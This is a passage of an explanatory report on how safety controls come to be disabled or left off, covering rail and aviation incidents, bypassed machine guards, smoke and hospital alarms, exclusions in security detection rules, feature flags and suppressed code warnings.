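The control was the Automatic Warning System, which sounds a horn in the cab as a train approaches a signal at caution or danger and applies the brakes if the driver does not respond. Staff had isolated it in the leading cab because of a fault. The isolation was recent, unlike the years-long shutdowns on the Deepwater Horizon and at Guam. The driver knew he had no warning system. He missed two caution signals and braked too late for the red one.

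The train also carried a more advanced system, Automatic Train Protection, which can brake a train that is going too fast for the signals ahead, but it was not in use on that journey. The public inquiry, led by the engineer and barrister John Uff, treated the driver's failure to respond to the signals as the immediate cause and the loss of the warning system as a contributing cause.

The Southall crash shows that turning off a control can be dangerous even when it is brief and permitted. Nothing adequate replaced the disabled warning system. The driver was alone in the cab and the train was running at normal speed, so the only substitute was the driver's own attention, and the system existed to catch lapses in that attention. A second person in the cab or a lower speed limit would have given some independent protection.

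### The Pentagon hotline: a control that nobody chose to disable

A control can also stop working without anyone deciding to disable it. A direct telephone line between the Army heliport at the Pentagon and the control tower at Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport let military and civilian controllers coordinate flights. The line stopped working in March 2022, but the FAA did not find out until after a near miss on 1 May 2025.

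Two weeks after the near miss, Franklin McIntosh, a senior FAA official, confirmed to a Senate committee that the hotline between the Pentagon and DCA airport had not worked since 2022 (Hernandez, 2025). The agency attributed the failure to the construction of a new control tower at the Pentagon. The two facilities could still reach each other by ordinary telephone (Stars and Stripes, 2025).

Those telephones may explain why the failure went unnoticed for so long. If controllers could make the same call on another line, they had little need to pick up the hotline and find it dead, and little inconvenience to prompt a report. A routine test call would have revealed the problem on the first day it was due.

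Controllers told two airliners to abandon their landings because an Army helicopter was circling near the Pentagon. One airliner and the helicopter came within 0.4 miles of each other horizontally and 200 feet vertically, according to FOX 5 DC's *New NTSB report reveals details of near-miss at Reagan National Airport*. Senator Ted Cruz said the dead phone line might have contributed to the near miss.

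The evidence for the hotline's role is weak. McIntosh testified that the helicopter should not have entered the airspace without a controller's permission, and said he did not know why it had. The Army denied that the helicopter had left its approved path. *Army completes review of May 1 DCA flight event* (2025) attributes one aborted landing to how the airport tower sequenced traffic and the other to conflicting position data from old tracking systems. It also says the helicopter's crew communicated directly with the airport tower when they broke off their own first landing. Jeff Guzzetti, a former accident investigator, told Stars and Stripes that three years of ignorance was "troublesome", but he was not sure what the hotline was for when controllers had other ways to talk.

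There is even less reason to connect the line with the January 2025 collision of an Army helicopter and an airliner near the same airport, which killed 67 people. The NTSB blamed systemic failures in airspace design, safety oversight and risk management by the FAA and the Army (*Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington*, 2026).

The FAA's response was more useful than the argument about blame because it gave the Army a reason to get the hotline repaired. The FAA insisted that the hotline be working before helicopter flights around the airport resumed. The Pentagon had re-established it by December 2025, according to WTOP's *Congressional report critical of military actions in January crash near Reagan National* (2025).

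### The limits of accident reports as evidence

Accident investigators seldom visit the plants, airports and railways where a control was off and no accident followed, so their reports cannot show how much a disabled control raises the risk.

Suppose that investigators found a bypassed control at 8 out of 10 accident sites. That sounds damning, but its meaning depends on the sites that had no accident. If 2 out of 10 of those also had a bypassed control, and accidents are rare, sites with a bypass have accidents about 16 times as often as sites without one:

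(0.8 / 0.2) ÷ (0.2 / 0.8) = 16

If 8 out of 10 ordinary sites had a bypassed control, the ratio would be 1, and sites with a bypass would be no more likely to have an accident than sites without one. Even a ratio of 16 would not prove that bypasses caused the accidents, because a badly run site may bypass more controls and have more accidents for other reasons. The Deepwater Horizon, for instance, had a poor maintenance record as well as inhibited detectors.

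The FAA partly avoided this problem after the Guam crash because it also checked systems that had not been involved in an accident. It recertified the low-altitude warning at all 193 sites that had it and found a problem at one, Fayetteville, North Carolina, where nobody had adapted the settings to a new radar. It then flew aircraft through the airspace at 23 sites to test the warnings and found a previously unknown area at Florence, South Carolina, where the warning was inhibited. According to the NTSB chronology, inspections of new radars had not been required to cover the warning system. The recertification had apparently missed the gap at Florence, so even a survey of every site can undercount disabled controls if the test is not realistic enough.

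Hindsight creates a different error. Once people know how an accident happened, they can easily imagine the missing control working perfectly and everyone responding in time. At Guam, an alert would have helped only if a radar controller had noticed it and told the tower, the tower controller had told the crew, and the crew had pulled up. If each of those three steps fails 1 time in 10, the typical figure that Britain's safety regulator gives for an operator's action, all three succeed with probability

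0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.73

On those assumptions, the alert would have failed to save the aircraft about one time in four. The real chance of saving it could have been lower, because the uninhibited system sounded so many false alerts that staff had agreed to silence it, and controllers might have dismissed a genuine one. The fair comparison is between the inhibited system and either the noisy one it replaced or the better-tuned one that staff could have built, since a perfect system was never available.

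Legal disputes can strengthen the effect of hindsight. After Williams's testimony, law professor Richard Nagareda told the Wall Street Journal that people's belief that any disaster must have been preventable helps a plaintiff who can point to something the company could have done, according to PBS NewsHour. Transocean had the opposite incentive, to show that its alarms were sound. Official investigators have less at stake in a lawsuit, although the FAA and the Army were each explaining events in which their own conduct was in question.

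Accident reports are much stronger evidence of how a control came to stay off than of what it would have achieved. Investigators can establish when software went live at Guam, or that switches beside a furnace in Rotterdam had no timers, without guessing what a working alarm would have done. The five cases differ so much that no single remedy would have dealt with all of them, but they cannot show how controls most often come to stay off.

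| Case | Time off | Why the control stayed off | Its part in the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | About a year for the alarm and five years for the shutdown system, by Williams's account | Managers had accepted it as normal | One of many failures; its effect on the explosion is unproven |
| Guam, 1997 | Two and a half years | Staff copied an undocumented temporary setting into new software | Contributing factor, behind the crew's errors |
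| Rotterdam, 2017 | Repeated bypasses, even after the company added timers | Operators could avoid the time limit by using older switches | One of several causes |
| Southall, 1997 | A short time, after a fault | The rules allowed the train to run without it | Contributing factor, behind the driver's missed signals |
| Pentagon hotline, 2022–25 | More than three years | The line failed, and the FAA did not notice | Unproven |

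## How often are controls left off when no accident follows?

Accident reports cannot show how common disabled controls are on an ordinary day, and few researchers have tried to find out. The best figures come from German factories and American homes, and the evidence from hospitals is thinner. The results depend heavily on whether researchers tested the controls themselves or asked people about them.

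### Machine guards in German factories

A machine guard keeps people away from moving parts. It may be a fixed fence, a light barrier, or an interlocked door, which stops the machine when opened. Operators often defeat the interlock by bridging its switch or inserting a spare actuator, so that the machine registers the door as closed.

Apfeld, Huelke and colleagues surveyed inspectors, companies' safety specialists and people on training courses for *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* (2006), a study for Germany's statutory accident insurers. They asked them to estimate how many protective devices were bypassed in metalworking firms. On average, the 940 respondents estimated that 14 per cent were constantly bypassed and another 23 per cent temporarily, according to the German text published by DGUV, the insurers' umbrella organisation.

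Together these make up the 37 per cent that people usually quote from the study. The figure is an average of widely varying opinions. The companies' safety specialists put the total at 32 per cent, and the inspectors put it at 38 per cent. The specialists see their machines every day, but they may play down a problem that reflects badly on them. Inspectors may remember the bad firms best, although they visit more firms than the specialists do.

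For the second part of the study, inspectors filled in a detailed questionnaire on 202 machines where they had found a bypassed guard during a factory visit or an employee had pointed one out. Because every machine in this group had a bypass, the data cannot show how common bypasses are, but they do show how often bypasses were left in place. In 69 per cent of cases, staff who had bypassed a guard for a particular kind of work left it bypassed when the machine went back to automatic running. DGUV reports that about 90 per cent of the bypasses could have been undone quickly.

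So difficulty in restoring the guards does not explain why they stayed off. Some operators probably wanted them off all the time, since automatic running was one of the reasons for the bypass on 100 of the machines. The 69 per cent figure also overstates how often people forget or decline to restore a guard, because an inspector is much more likely to find a long bypass than a short one. Suppose a factory's staff bypass guards 100 times a year, 99 times for an hour and once for the whole year. An inspector who arrives at a random moment will find the year-long bypass but has only about a 1 per cent chance of finding any of the others.

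In 15 per cent of cases, the guard was already bypassed when the operator first worked on the machine. About 5 per cent of operators did not know that it was bypassed. Those who knew were not very worried. On a scale from 1 to 6, operators rated the danger at 2.5 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. However, inspectors completed only about 31 per cent of the questionnaires on site and sometimes answered for the operator, so the finer details are based partly on memory and guesswork.

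The most common reason for bypassing a guard was to save time. Of the 1,605 reasons that the 940 respondents gave, 43 per cent were about working faster, time pressure or higher output. When the researchers asked how bypassing helped the operators of the 202 machines, about a quarter of the answers were about speed and productivity, but more than 9 per cent were that the job could not be done otherwise. Between 30 and 40 per cent of the machines whose guards were bypassed for automatic running or for setting up had no safe way to do that work with the guard in place.

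### Has bypassing become less common?

Otto (2022), in *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, described the 2006 study as still the only systematic investigation of the subject. By then DGUV's research institute had done a follow-up survey, and DGUV reports the results in *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*.

| | Survey published in 2006 | Survey of 2020–22 |
|---|---|---|
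| Who answered | 940 people, about 65 per cent of them inspectors or safety specialists | 839 volunteers, mostly safety professionals |
| Industries | Metalworking | All |
| What they estimated | Share of protective devices | Share of machines |
| Permanently bypassed | 14% | 10% |
| Temporarily bypassed | 23% | 17% |
| Total | 37% | 27% |

The later survey covered industries that bypass fewer guards, so the fall from 37 to 27 per cent is not evidence of progress. Respondents from wood and metal firms, the closest match to the earlier group, put the total at 39.6 per cent.

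That does not prove that things got worse either, because the earlier survey counted devices and the later one counted machines. If a machine has three guards and each independently has a 14 per cent chance of being bypassed, the chance that at least one is bypassed is

1 − 0.86³ = 0.36

A fairly low rate of bypassing per guard can therefore produce a high rate per machine, and the figure of 39.6 per cent of machines may reflect fewer bypassed guards than before. Of the respondents, 57 per cent said that bypassing had declined over the previous ten years, and 19 per cent said that it had increased. But the institute recruited them through trade fairs, seminars, journals and social media, and people who answer a survey about bypassed guards may not be typical.

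The permanent bypasses matter most. In the later survey, a "temporary" bypass was one that staff made for certain tasks and then removed, so the 27 per cent is not the share of machines with a guard off at any one moment. If temporary bypasses were in place a tenth of the time, about 12 per cent of machines would have a guard off at any moment, and more than four fifths of those bypasses would be permanent. DGUV also notes that a permanent bypass endangers people who do not know about it.

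Half of the respondents knew of a case where a manager was aware of a bypass. Where managers tolerated bypassing, respondents estimated that 10.9 per cent of machines were permanently bypassed, compared with 5.7 per cent where managers did not. Respondents with tolerant managers were also about twice as likely to report that a bypass had caused an accident (36.8 against 17.9 per cent). These comparisons fit the Deepwater Horizon case, where managers had reportedly accepted the bypasses, but each respondent supplied both answers. A safety officer who looks hard for bypasses will probably find more of them and also learn more about what managers knew.

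### Smoke alarms in American homes

Field teams for the US Consumer Product Safety Commission surveyed 1,060 households, mostly between 2021 and 2024, and pressed the test button on 1,314 smoke and carbon monoxide alarms. The commission's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms (SCOA)* (2024) found that 15 per cent of households had alarms but none that worked, and another 1 per cent had no alarm.

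Among households that believed all their alarms worked, testing showed that 16 per cent had at least one with a problem. A third of households with smoke alarms never tested them. The true failure rate may be higher than the survey's, because only 6.9 per cent of contact attempts led to a completed survey, and people who let a stranger test their alarms may look after them better than others do.

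When CPSC launched the new survey, it said that its similar 1992 survey had found no working smoke alarm in 27 per cent of households. The drop from 27 to 16 per cent came mostly from more homes installing alarms. In 1992 about 12 per cent of homes had no smoke alarm, which leaves about 15 per cent with alarms that did not work. That share was about the same three decades later. The comparison is approximate because the new survey also counted working carbon monoxide alarms, but there is little sign that Americans have become better at keeping their alarms in service.

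Fire records help show how often somebody had removed the power from a smoke alarm. In *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires*, Ahrens (2019) analysed fire department reports for the National Fire Protection Association. Between 2012 and 2016, an alarm should have sounded but did not in about 25,700 home fires a year.

| Why the alarm failed | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Battery missing or disconnected | 43% |
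| Battery dead | 25% |
| Mains power failed, shut off or disconnected | 7% |
| Lack of cleaning | 7% |
| Defective unit | 5% |
| Poor installation or placement | 4% |
| Unclassified | 9% |

Alarms failed in 12 per cent of the fires large enough to set them off, and 43 per cent of those failures involved a missing or disconnected battery. That means about one in 20 alarm-equipped homes that had such a fire had a missing or disconnected battery at the time. Firefighters often could not tell why an alarm had failed, and the association distributed the unknown cases in proportion to the known ones. The 43 per cent may also be too high because a missing battery is easier to recognise in a burnt house than a dirty sensor.

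Unlike the accident investigations, these fire reports include fires in which the control worked. The 25,700 fires a year with a failed alarm killed about 440 people, or 17 for every 1,000 fires. Where the alarm operated, the rate was 5.7 per 1,000. The alarms don't account for all of this threefold difference, since households that neglect an alarm may also smoke more or live in less safe buildings. Many small fires are also missing from the statistics because the occupants put them out themselves. A working alarm reduces the risk of dying in a fire by 54 per cent according to the 2019 edition of the analysis, and by 60 per cent according to a newer edition reported in Firehouse's *Latest U.S. Smoke Alarm Data Reinforces Critical Importance of Fire Prevention Week* (2024).

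### How protection fades over time

A survey on a single day cannot show how long a control has been off. For homes, the closest thing to a measurement over time comes from Dallas. Ahrens reports that firefighters there installed alarms with long-life lithium batteries between 2001 and 2010, then went back in 2011 and 2012 to see what was left.

| Years since installation | Still present | Still working |
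|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 84% |
| 4 | 75% | 55% |
| 6 | 71% | 27% |
| 8 | 63% | 20% |
| 10 | 55% | 22% |

By the sixth year, only about a quarter of the alarms worked, even though their batteries are sometimes called "10-year" batteries. Most of the others were still on the ceiling, where they could make residents and visitors think the home was protected. More alarms were working after ten years than after eight because each row describes a different group of homes. There is no record of when each alarm stopped, so the figures don't show whether someone disabled it in its first month or its battery died in its fifth year. Suppressed software warnings are easier to date because the code's history usually records when each change was made.

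A similar follow-up in five states suggests that well-meant maintenance played a part. After eight to ten years, more than two thirds of the alarms had ordinary batteries instead of lithium ones. Of the alarms that still had lithium batteries, 78 per cent worked. Ahrens notes that reminders to change the battery when the clocks change can lead people to replace a long-lasting battery with a short-lived one.

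### Silenced monitors and missing alerts in hospitals

Hospital staff silence alarms far more often than householders do, and nobody has a good count of how many they leave off. In *Medical device alarm safety in hospitals* (2013), the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, reviewed 98 harmful alarm-related events from January 2009 to June 2012, 80 of which ended in death. Staff had inappropriately turned off alarm signals in 36 of the events, and alarm settings were wrong in 21, for example because the limits did not suit the patient. Some events had more than one cause. Hospitals report such events voluntarily, so the real number was certainly higher, and the figures exclude the many silenced alarms that did no harm.

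Hospitals also lose controls that nobody meant to switch off. Their electronic record systems warn doctors about problems such as an overdue test or a dangerous combination of drugs. Wright and colleagues (2016), in *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, investigated four faults in these alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. Two had made alerts stop appearing.

One of those alerts reminded doctors to order thyroid tests for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can harm the thyroid gland. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed in another part of the system, but the alert's rule still checked for the old code. New patients therefore did not trigger the alert, while patients whose records carried the old code still did. As those patients came off the drug, the number of alerts fell gradually, so there was no sudden drop for anyone to notice.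 The fault lasted for years, until the alert failed to appear while Wright was demonstrating the software. The other alert, for lead screening in children, stopped after someone accidentally edited its rule.

The researchers also surveyed the doctors in charge of information systems at other hospitals. Of the 29 who replied, 93 per cent had seen at least one malfunction in their alerts, and two thirds saw one at least once a year. The sample is small, and the malfunctions included alerts that appeared when they should not have. Even so, the survey suggests that the Boston hospital was not unusual, and hospitals can only report the faults they have found.

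That last problem affects any survey that relies on asking people. A safety officer can estimate how many guards staff have bypassed on purpose, but not how many alerts have stopped without anyone noticing. The German figures are therefore best read as estimates of deliberate bypassing that leave out accidental losses. The tests in American homes detected both deliberate and accidental losses, because an alarm that does not sound fails the test whatever the reason.

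### How much nuisance alarms explain

Nuisance alarms are the usual explanation for disabled controls, and a good one for smoke alarms. Among American households that gave a reason for having a disabled smoke alarm, nearly half blamed nuisance or continuous alarms. In a 2010 poll that Ahrens cites, 73 per cent of people whose alarm had sounded in the past year said cooking was the cause, and none said it was a fire. Alarms installed in kitchens were also less likely to be working in the five-state follow-up.

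However, annoyance would explain only half of the alarm failures at fires, even if it were the reason for every missing battery and disconnected mains supply. Flat batteries, dirt and defects account for most of the rest. The two groups are not entirely separate, because some people respond to the low-battery chirp by taking the battery out and not replacing it.

Some of the annoying alarms were useful, too. In the same poll, where people could give more than one answer, 63 per cent said that normal cooking, smoking or steam had set off their alarm the last time it sounded, and 22 per cent said it had warned them of something that could have become a fire. An alarm that sounded only for real fires would be less irritating, but it would miss some of these early hazards.

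The Joint Commission cited estimates that between 85 and 99 per cent of hospital alarm signals need no clinical action, which gives staff a strong reason to silence them. The amiodarone alert, however, disappeared because of a code change, not because staff silenced it. At most, the volume of other alerts may have made its absence harder to notice.

Machine guards get in the way by blocking the operator's view or stopping the machine during a job that requires it to move. They seldom raise false alarms, so nuisance alarms explain little about why people defeat them. In the later German survey, 63 per cent of respondents said that guards were most often defeated for troubleshooting and clearing faults, and 52 per cent named setting up. A safe operating mode designed for that work might help, but a more accurate sensor would not help much.

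## How long do suppressed warnings and feature flags last in software?

Software records, unlike the surveys of factories and homes, can show how long each control stayed off. Programmers usually keep code in a version control system, which stores every change with its date and author, so a researcher can find when someone silenced a warning and when, if ever, someone restored it.

### Timing things that have not ended

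Even with exact dates, researchers can easily get durations wrong, because many of the warnings are still suppressed when they stop looking. Suppose a security team adds five exclusions to its alert rules during one year, and a researcher reads the record on 31 December.

| Exclusion | Time on record | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 months | The team removed it |
| B | 3 months | Still active on 31 December |
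| C | 4 months | The team removed it |
| D | 12 months | Still active on 31 December |
| E | 12 months | Still active on 31 December |

The two exclusions that ended lasted three months on average. That average would be a poor estimate of how long exclusions last, because D and E have already lasted four times as long. Waiting for all five to end could take decades.

Survival analysis solves this by using each item for as long as its record runs. In its most common form, the Kaplan-Meier method, the researcher works out the share that survives each removal and multiplies the shares together. When the team removed A at two months, all five exclusions had a record that long, so 4 out of 5 survived. B's record stops at three months and reveals nothing about the fourth. When the team removed C at four months, only C, D and E were left to observe, and 2 of those 3 survived. The estimated share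 that lasts beyond four months is therefore

4/5 × 2/3 = 0.53

Statisticians call B, D and E censored, meaning that the record stops before they end. The median survival time is when the estimate falls to one half. Here it never falls that far, so there is no median to report. The method assumes that the censored items would have gone on much like the others, which may be wrong if, for example, the team has recently become more careful.

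Estimates of how long code lasts can be badly wrong. Gurov (2026), in *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code*, followed 32.5 million lines in 120 software projects and reported the study's own early errors. Counting moved or reworded lines as deleted cut the median life of a line from 3.0 years to 1.3. Analyzing only lines that developers had already removed would have excluded about three quarters of the sample. Of the 22 published studies of code lifespan that Gurov checked, 15 used survival methods and three measured only code that had disappeared. The corrected median of 3.0 years is a useful baseline for other things programmers leave in their code, including suppressed warnings and feature flags.

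### Exclusions in security rules

Companies watch for intruders with detection rules, which raise an alert whenever an entry in a computer's logs matches a set pattern. When ordinary activity keeps setting off a rule, someone usually adds an exclusion for that activity. Most companies keep their rules secret, but security staff from many organisations contribute to SigmaHQ, a public collection that many monitoring products use.

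In *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, Long and Evans (2026) examined nine years of changes to the detection rules in SigmaHQ and a similar collection. They found that the rules did not stabilize with age, and many alternated between changes to catch more and changes to reduce false alarms. When maintainers of the SigmaHQ rules reversed a change, they took a median of 114.5 hours, or less than five days. This figure excludes changes that nobody reversed, so it does not show that maintainers generally restore rules promptly.

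In August 2026, two other researchers, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, used the same records in *The Exclusion Ratchet* to follow every exclusion from the day it was added, whether or not it was ever removed. They analysed 8,234 revisions, made between December 2016 and April 2026, that changed what a rule looked for.

Maintainers do not label their exclusions, so the researchers wrote a program to recognise them. It breaks each version of a rule into separate tests, such as "the program has this name", and sorts them into tests that select events and tests that exclude them. It then compares three counts before and after each revision:

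- E, the number of excluding tests
- V, the number of values listed in those tests
- S, the number of selecting tests

The program records a new exclusion if E rises, or if E stays the same and V rises, provided that S does not rise.

For example, a rule might raise an alert when a program copies files in bulk. Adding "unless it is the nightly backup program" raises E from 0 to 1. If the company later buys another backup program and someone adds it to the same list, E stays at 1 but V rises from 1 to 2. The rule now ignores more, although its structure looks the same. In the study, 31 per cent of exclusions took this less visible form. The condition on S deals with rules that grow. If a maintainer extends the rule to cover uploads but exempts one kind of upload, the rule catches more than before, so the study's program does not count the exception.

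One author checked the program by classifying 120 revisions by hand, without seeing the maintainers' explanations. The author agreed with 83 per cent of the exclusions the program reported, leaving out those the author could not classify. The program found an estimated 91 per cent of the real exclusions. But the author could not classify 27 of the 120 revisions from the text alone, and nobody else repeated the exercise.

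Over the nine years, the program counted 1,642 revisions that added exclusions and 304 that removed them, a ratio of 5.4 to 1. If its error rate holds throughout, about 1,360 of the additions were genuine. Of the 559 rules whose exclusions changed, 481 ended up with more than they started with and 37 with fewer.

Any growing collection gains more items than it loses, so the ratio is weak evidence of how long an exclusion lasts. The survival estimates are more informative.

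| Time since the exclusion went in | Still in force |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 96.6% |
| 6 months | 93.3% |
| 1 year | 89.9% |
| 3 years | 86.7% |

These figures come from 1,584 exclusions with measurable durations, of which maintainers removed 203. The median lifetime cannot be estimated, because the estimated share removed never comes close to half. Most removals happened early, and an exclusion that had lasted a year had less than a 4 per cent chance of being removed in the next two. After three years, about 13 per cent of the exclusions were gone, compared with half of the ordinary lines of code in Gurov's projects. That comparison is loose, since Gurov studied application code written in another language. The selecting tests in the same rules would make a better benchmark.

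The true persistence may be higher still. The program counts an exclusion as removed when the rule's counts fall back to their earlier level, even if the maintainer removed a different exclusion. In one rule whose history Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced, 24 of 27 exclusions were still in force, and maintainers had only respelled the other three. But roughly one in six of the exclusions the program detected was not really an exclusion, and these errors could make the estimate too high or too low.

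In October 2022, a maintainer added an exclusion to the same rule for all software in the standard program folders, with a comment asking anyone who used the rule to replace it with exclusions for the specific applications they had. The broad exclusion was still there three and a half years later.

### Do maintainers revisit the riskiest exclusions sooner?

An exclusion matters more when no other rule would catch what it lets through. To see whether maintainers took this into account, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran used the labels that link each rule to MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attack techniques. The collection covered 329 techniques, 84 of which had only one rule.

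| | Only rule for a technique | Other rules cover it too |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions | 71 | 1,268 |
| Still in force | 63 (89%) | 1,093 (86%) |

The two survival curves did not differ significantly (p = 0.49). Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. The paper concludes that maintainers do not weigh the consequences when deciding which exclusions to revisit.

That conclusion is a little too strong. Maintainers removed only 8 exclusions in the smaller group, too few to detect a moderate difference. A rough calculation from the table's counts gives a 95 per cent range of 0.4 to 1.7 for the removal rate in that group relative to the other. So the study rules out a policy of clearing the riskiest exclusions several times faster than the rest, but not a mild preference in either direction. The labels are also imperfect because rule writers choose them and nobody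 checks them against what the rule detects.

### What shared rules cannot show

SigmaHQ is a library of rules for companies to copy, so the 86.7 per cent describes the rules before companies change them. A company can delete a rule's exclusions, add dozens of its own or never switch the rule on. Live systems could therefore be better or worse than the library. A company's security team knows its own software and can drop exclusions for products it does not use, but it also has its own false alarms to silence and no outside contributors to notice when it excludes too much.

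An old exclusion can still be correct. For example, a rule that ignores the nightly backup should keep ignoring it for as long as the backup runs. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran could not judge whether the excluded activity was harmless, because that depends on the computers being monitored, but they did estimate how easily malicious software could match an exclusion. About 64 per cent of the file names and locations in the exclusions could be matched without special privileges. Another 33 per cent required privileged access, which made them less useful to an attacker. The study did not look for attacks that had used these gaps.

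An exclusion of this kind usually has no end date, and nobody has the job of reviewing it. It is therefore permanent from its first day under the definition used for other controls, but only for the activity it covers.

### Feature flags in Kubernetes and GitLab

Developers generally intend feature flags to be temporary. They put a new function behind a switch, turn it on for a few users, and delete the switch once the function has proved reliable. *Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, April 2026) measured how long these switches stayed in Kubernetes and GitLab, two large open-source projects. Kubernetes manages applications that run across many computers, and programmers use GitLab to store and build their code.

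| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Flag history | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Active in August 2025 | 155 | 403 |
| Median survival | 734 days | 185 days |
| Longest life of any removed flag | 2,305 days | 1,696 days |
| Active flags that have outlived it | 8 | 25 |

Developers removed these flags far more reliably than maintainers removed exclusions from detection rules. Kubernetes added 1.3 flags for each one it removed and GitLab added 1.1, while maintainers added 5.4 exclusions for each one they removed. Both projects tell developers to remove a flag when its feature is stable, and Kubernetes developers sometimes write the planned removal version beside the flag. Expecting flags to be removed may explain part of the difference. Another likely reason is that a flag is no longer needed once its feature is finished,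 whereas a program that prompted an exclusion, such as backup software, may run indefinitely.

Counting only the flags that developers have removed can understate how long flags last. In Kubernetes, removed flags lasted 472 days on average, but when active flags are included, half of all flags survive for at least 734 days. In GitLab, where developers remove flags faster, the two figures are much closer, at 166 and 185 days.

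#### Six release cycles, or perhaps eight

Tërnava suggests that the fourfold gap between the projects mostly reflects how often they release. GitLab releases monthly and Kubernetes about quarterly, but the median flag lasts 6.2 releases in GitLab and 6.1 in Kubernetes. Counting in releases instead of days makes sense if developers remove old flags when they release.

However, the Kubernetes figure depends on the length of a release cycle. Dividing 734 days by 6.1 gives a 120-day cycle, or three releases a year. If releases were truly quarterly, the median flag would last about eight cycles. The two projects would still be much closer in releases than in days, but two projects are too few to establish a general rule or to show that six releases is a normal age for a flag.

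#### How reorganising the code inflates the counts

Some of the 603 flag additions counted in Kubernetes were flags that already existed. Developers changed how they declared 65 flags in 2019, and they sorted the list alphabetically in 2022 and 2025. A program that reads the change history counts a moved line as one removal and one addition. Based on the study's description, the three reorganisations account for about 211 of the additions. Subtracting 211 from both totals leaves roughly 392 additions and 237 removals, so developers would have removed about 60 per cent of the flags they added, not 74 per cent.

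The number of active flags does not change, since each false addition has a matching false removal. Tërnava reports that lifespans are also little affected, because the analysis kept the reorganised flags' original creation dates. In GitLab, however, developers moved 222 flags into the main code in a single migration in late 2020, so some of those flags may be older than their recorded dates.

#### The flags that outlived every removed one

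Tërnava calls 8 feature flags in Kubernetes and 25 in GitLab de facto permanent because each has lasted longer than any flag that developers ever removed. They make up about 5 per cent of the active flags in Kubernetes and about 6 per cent in GitLab. One of the Kubernetes flags has been at the earliest experimental stage since 2019.

This test is easy to apply, but a single deletion can shift its threshold. If a developer deleted a 2,400-day-old Kubernetes flag tomorrow, the threshold would jump and some of the other flags would stop counting as permanent, even though nobody had changed them. GitLab's flag files go back only 1,872 days, so the 25 flags older than 1,696 days must all date from 2020, the year of the migration, and may be left over from that one unusual event. A better test would be whether each flag has an owner and a removal plan, as with any other temporary change.

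#### Why most flags are not safety controls

Most feature flags have nothing to do with safety. A flag that keeps an experimental function off for six years clutters the code and makes it harder to test, but it doesn't reduce anyone's protection. A flag that controls a safety check also does no immediate harm while the check stays on. The dangerous flags are those used to turn a check off, such as the one that disabled the upload scanner during an outage, and neither project's figures separate them from the rest.

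The study therefore supports only the limited point that developers in two well-run projects left some flags in place for years, despite clear instructions to remove them. Earlier work supports this. *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Fatima and Williams, 2022) describes a study of 12 Python projects in which developers removed 75 per cent of flags within 49 weeks but left some that they had never designed to last. It also cites a survey in which practitioners knew that removing old flags was important, yet used clean-up practices less than any other kind of practice.

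### Knight Capital and the reused flag

An old feature flag can do serious damage if someone reuses it for a new purpose. Knight Capital, an American stock-trading firm, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012 after reusing one. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described the causes in a 2013 order.

Knight had stopped using a trading function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. As a safety control, the function originally had a counter that tracked how many shares it had bought or sold, so that it would stop once it had filled an order. In 2005, programmers moved the counter to another part of the system and did not retest Power Peg. The function would no longer stop after filling an order, but nobody noticed because it was not in use.

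In July 2012, Knight installed software that reused Power Peg's old flag to switch on a different function, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. When trading opened on 1 August, the flag started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. Power Peg kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. Before the market opened, an automatic system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed those messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

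If Knight had deleted the old code or given the new function its own flag, the missed server would probably have caused a much smaller problem. The loss shows that a disabled control can stay harmless for years because the code it protects is also off, and that anyone who turns that code back on needs to check the control. It does not show that old flags are often dangerous.

### Suppressed warnings in code

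Programmers also use tools that read code without running it and warn about likely mistakes, from untidy names to security holes. They can suppress a warning with a short note in the code or through a configuration file. *Quieting the Static* (Liargkovas, Panourgia and Spinellis, 2023) examined suppressions in 1,425 Java projects that used two related tools. Only 13 per cent of the projects suppressed warnings through a configuration file, and 7 per cent through notes in the code.

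The researchers then classified about 700 suppressions by hand. Outright false alarms made up only 4 to 5 per cent. In about 30 per cent, the warning was correct and the developers had put off the repair. These suppressions are the closest equivalent to a bypassed interlock awaiting maintenance. Because the researchers looked at a single snapshot of each project, they could not measure how long the repairs had been delayed.

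Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) added the missing dates in *An Empirical Study of Suppressed Static Analysis Warnings*. They counted 7,357 suppressions in 46 popular Python projects, then followed the histories of 2,146 suppressions in ten of those projects. The number in a project generally rose over time. Developers either removed a suppression within a few months or left it for a long time, and some in one project had lasted from 2015 to 2023. The detection rules showed a similar pattern, with removal coming early or hardly at all. Hu and colleagues charted the lifetimes but did not estimate a survival curve, so their study has no equivalent of the 86.7 per cent.

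Much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about why people suppress warnings comes from how they define false alarms. Hu and colleagues attributed 34 per cent of suppressed warnings to false alarms. Liargkovas and colleagues had a separate category for warnings based on a wrong assumption built into the tool, and adding it to their false alarms gives 38 to 45 per cent. On either count, a large share of the suppressed warnings gave developers nothing to fix.

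In the ten Python projects, 50.8 per cent of suppressions no longer hid a warning. In some cases, a programmer had fixed the problem but forgotten to delete the suppression comment. In others, the tool's makers had renamed a warning, so comments with the old name stopped working. The proportion ranged from 3 out of 104 suppressions in one project to 136 out of 138 in another, so the overall figure is a poor guide to any single project.

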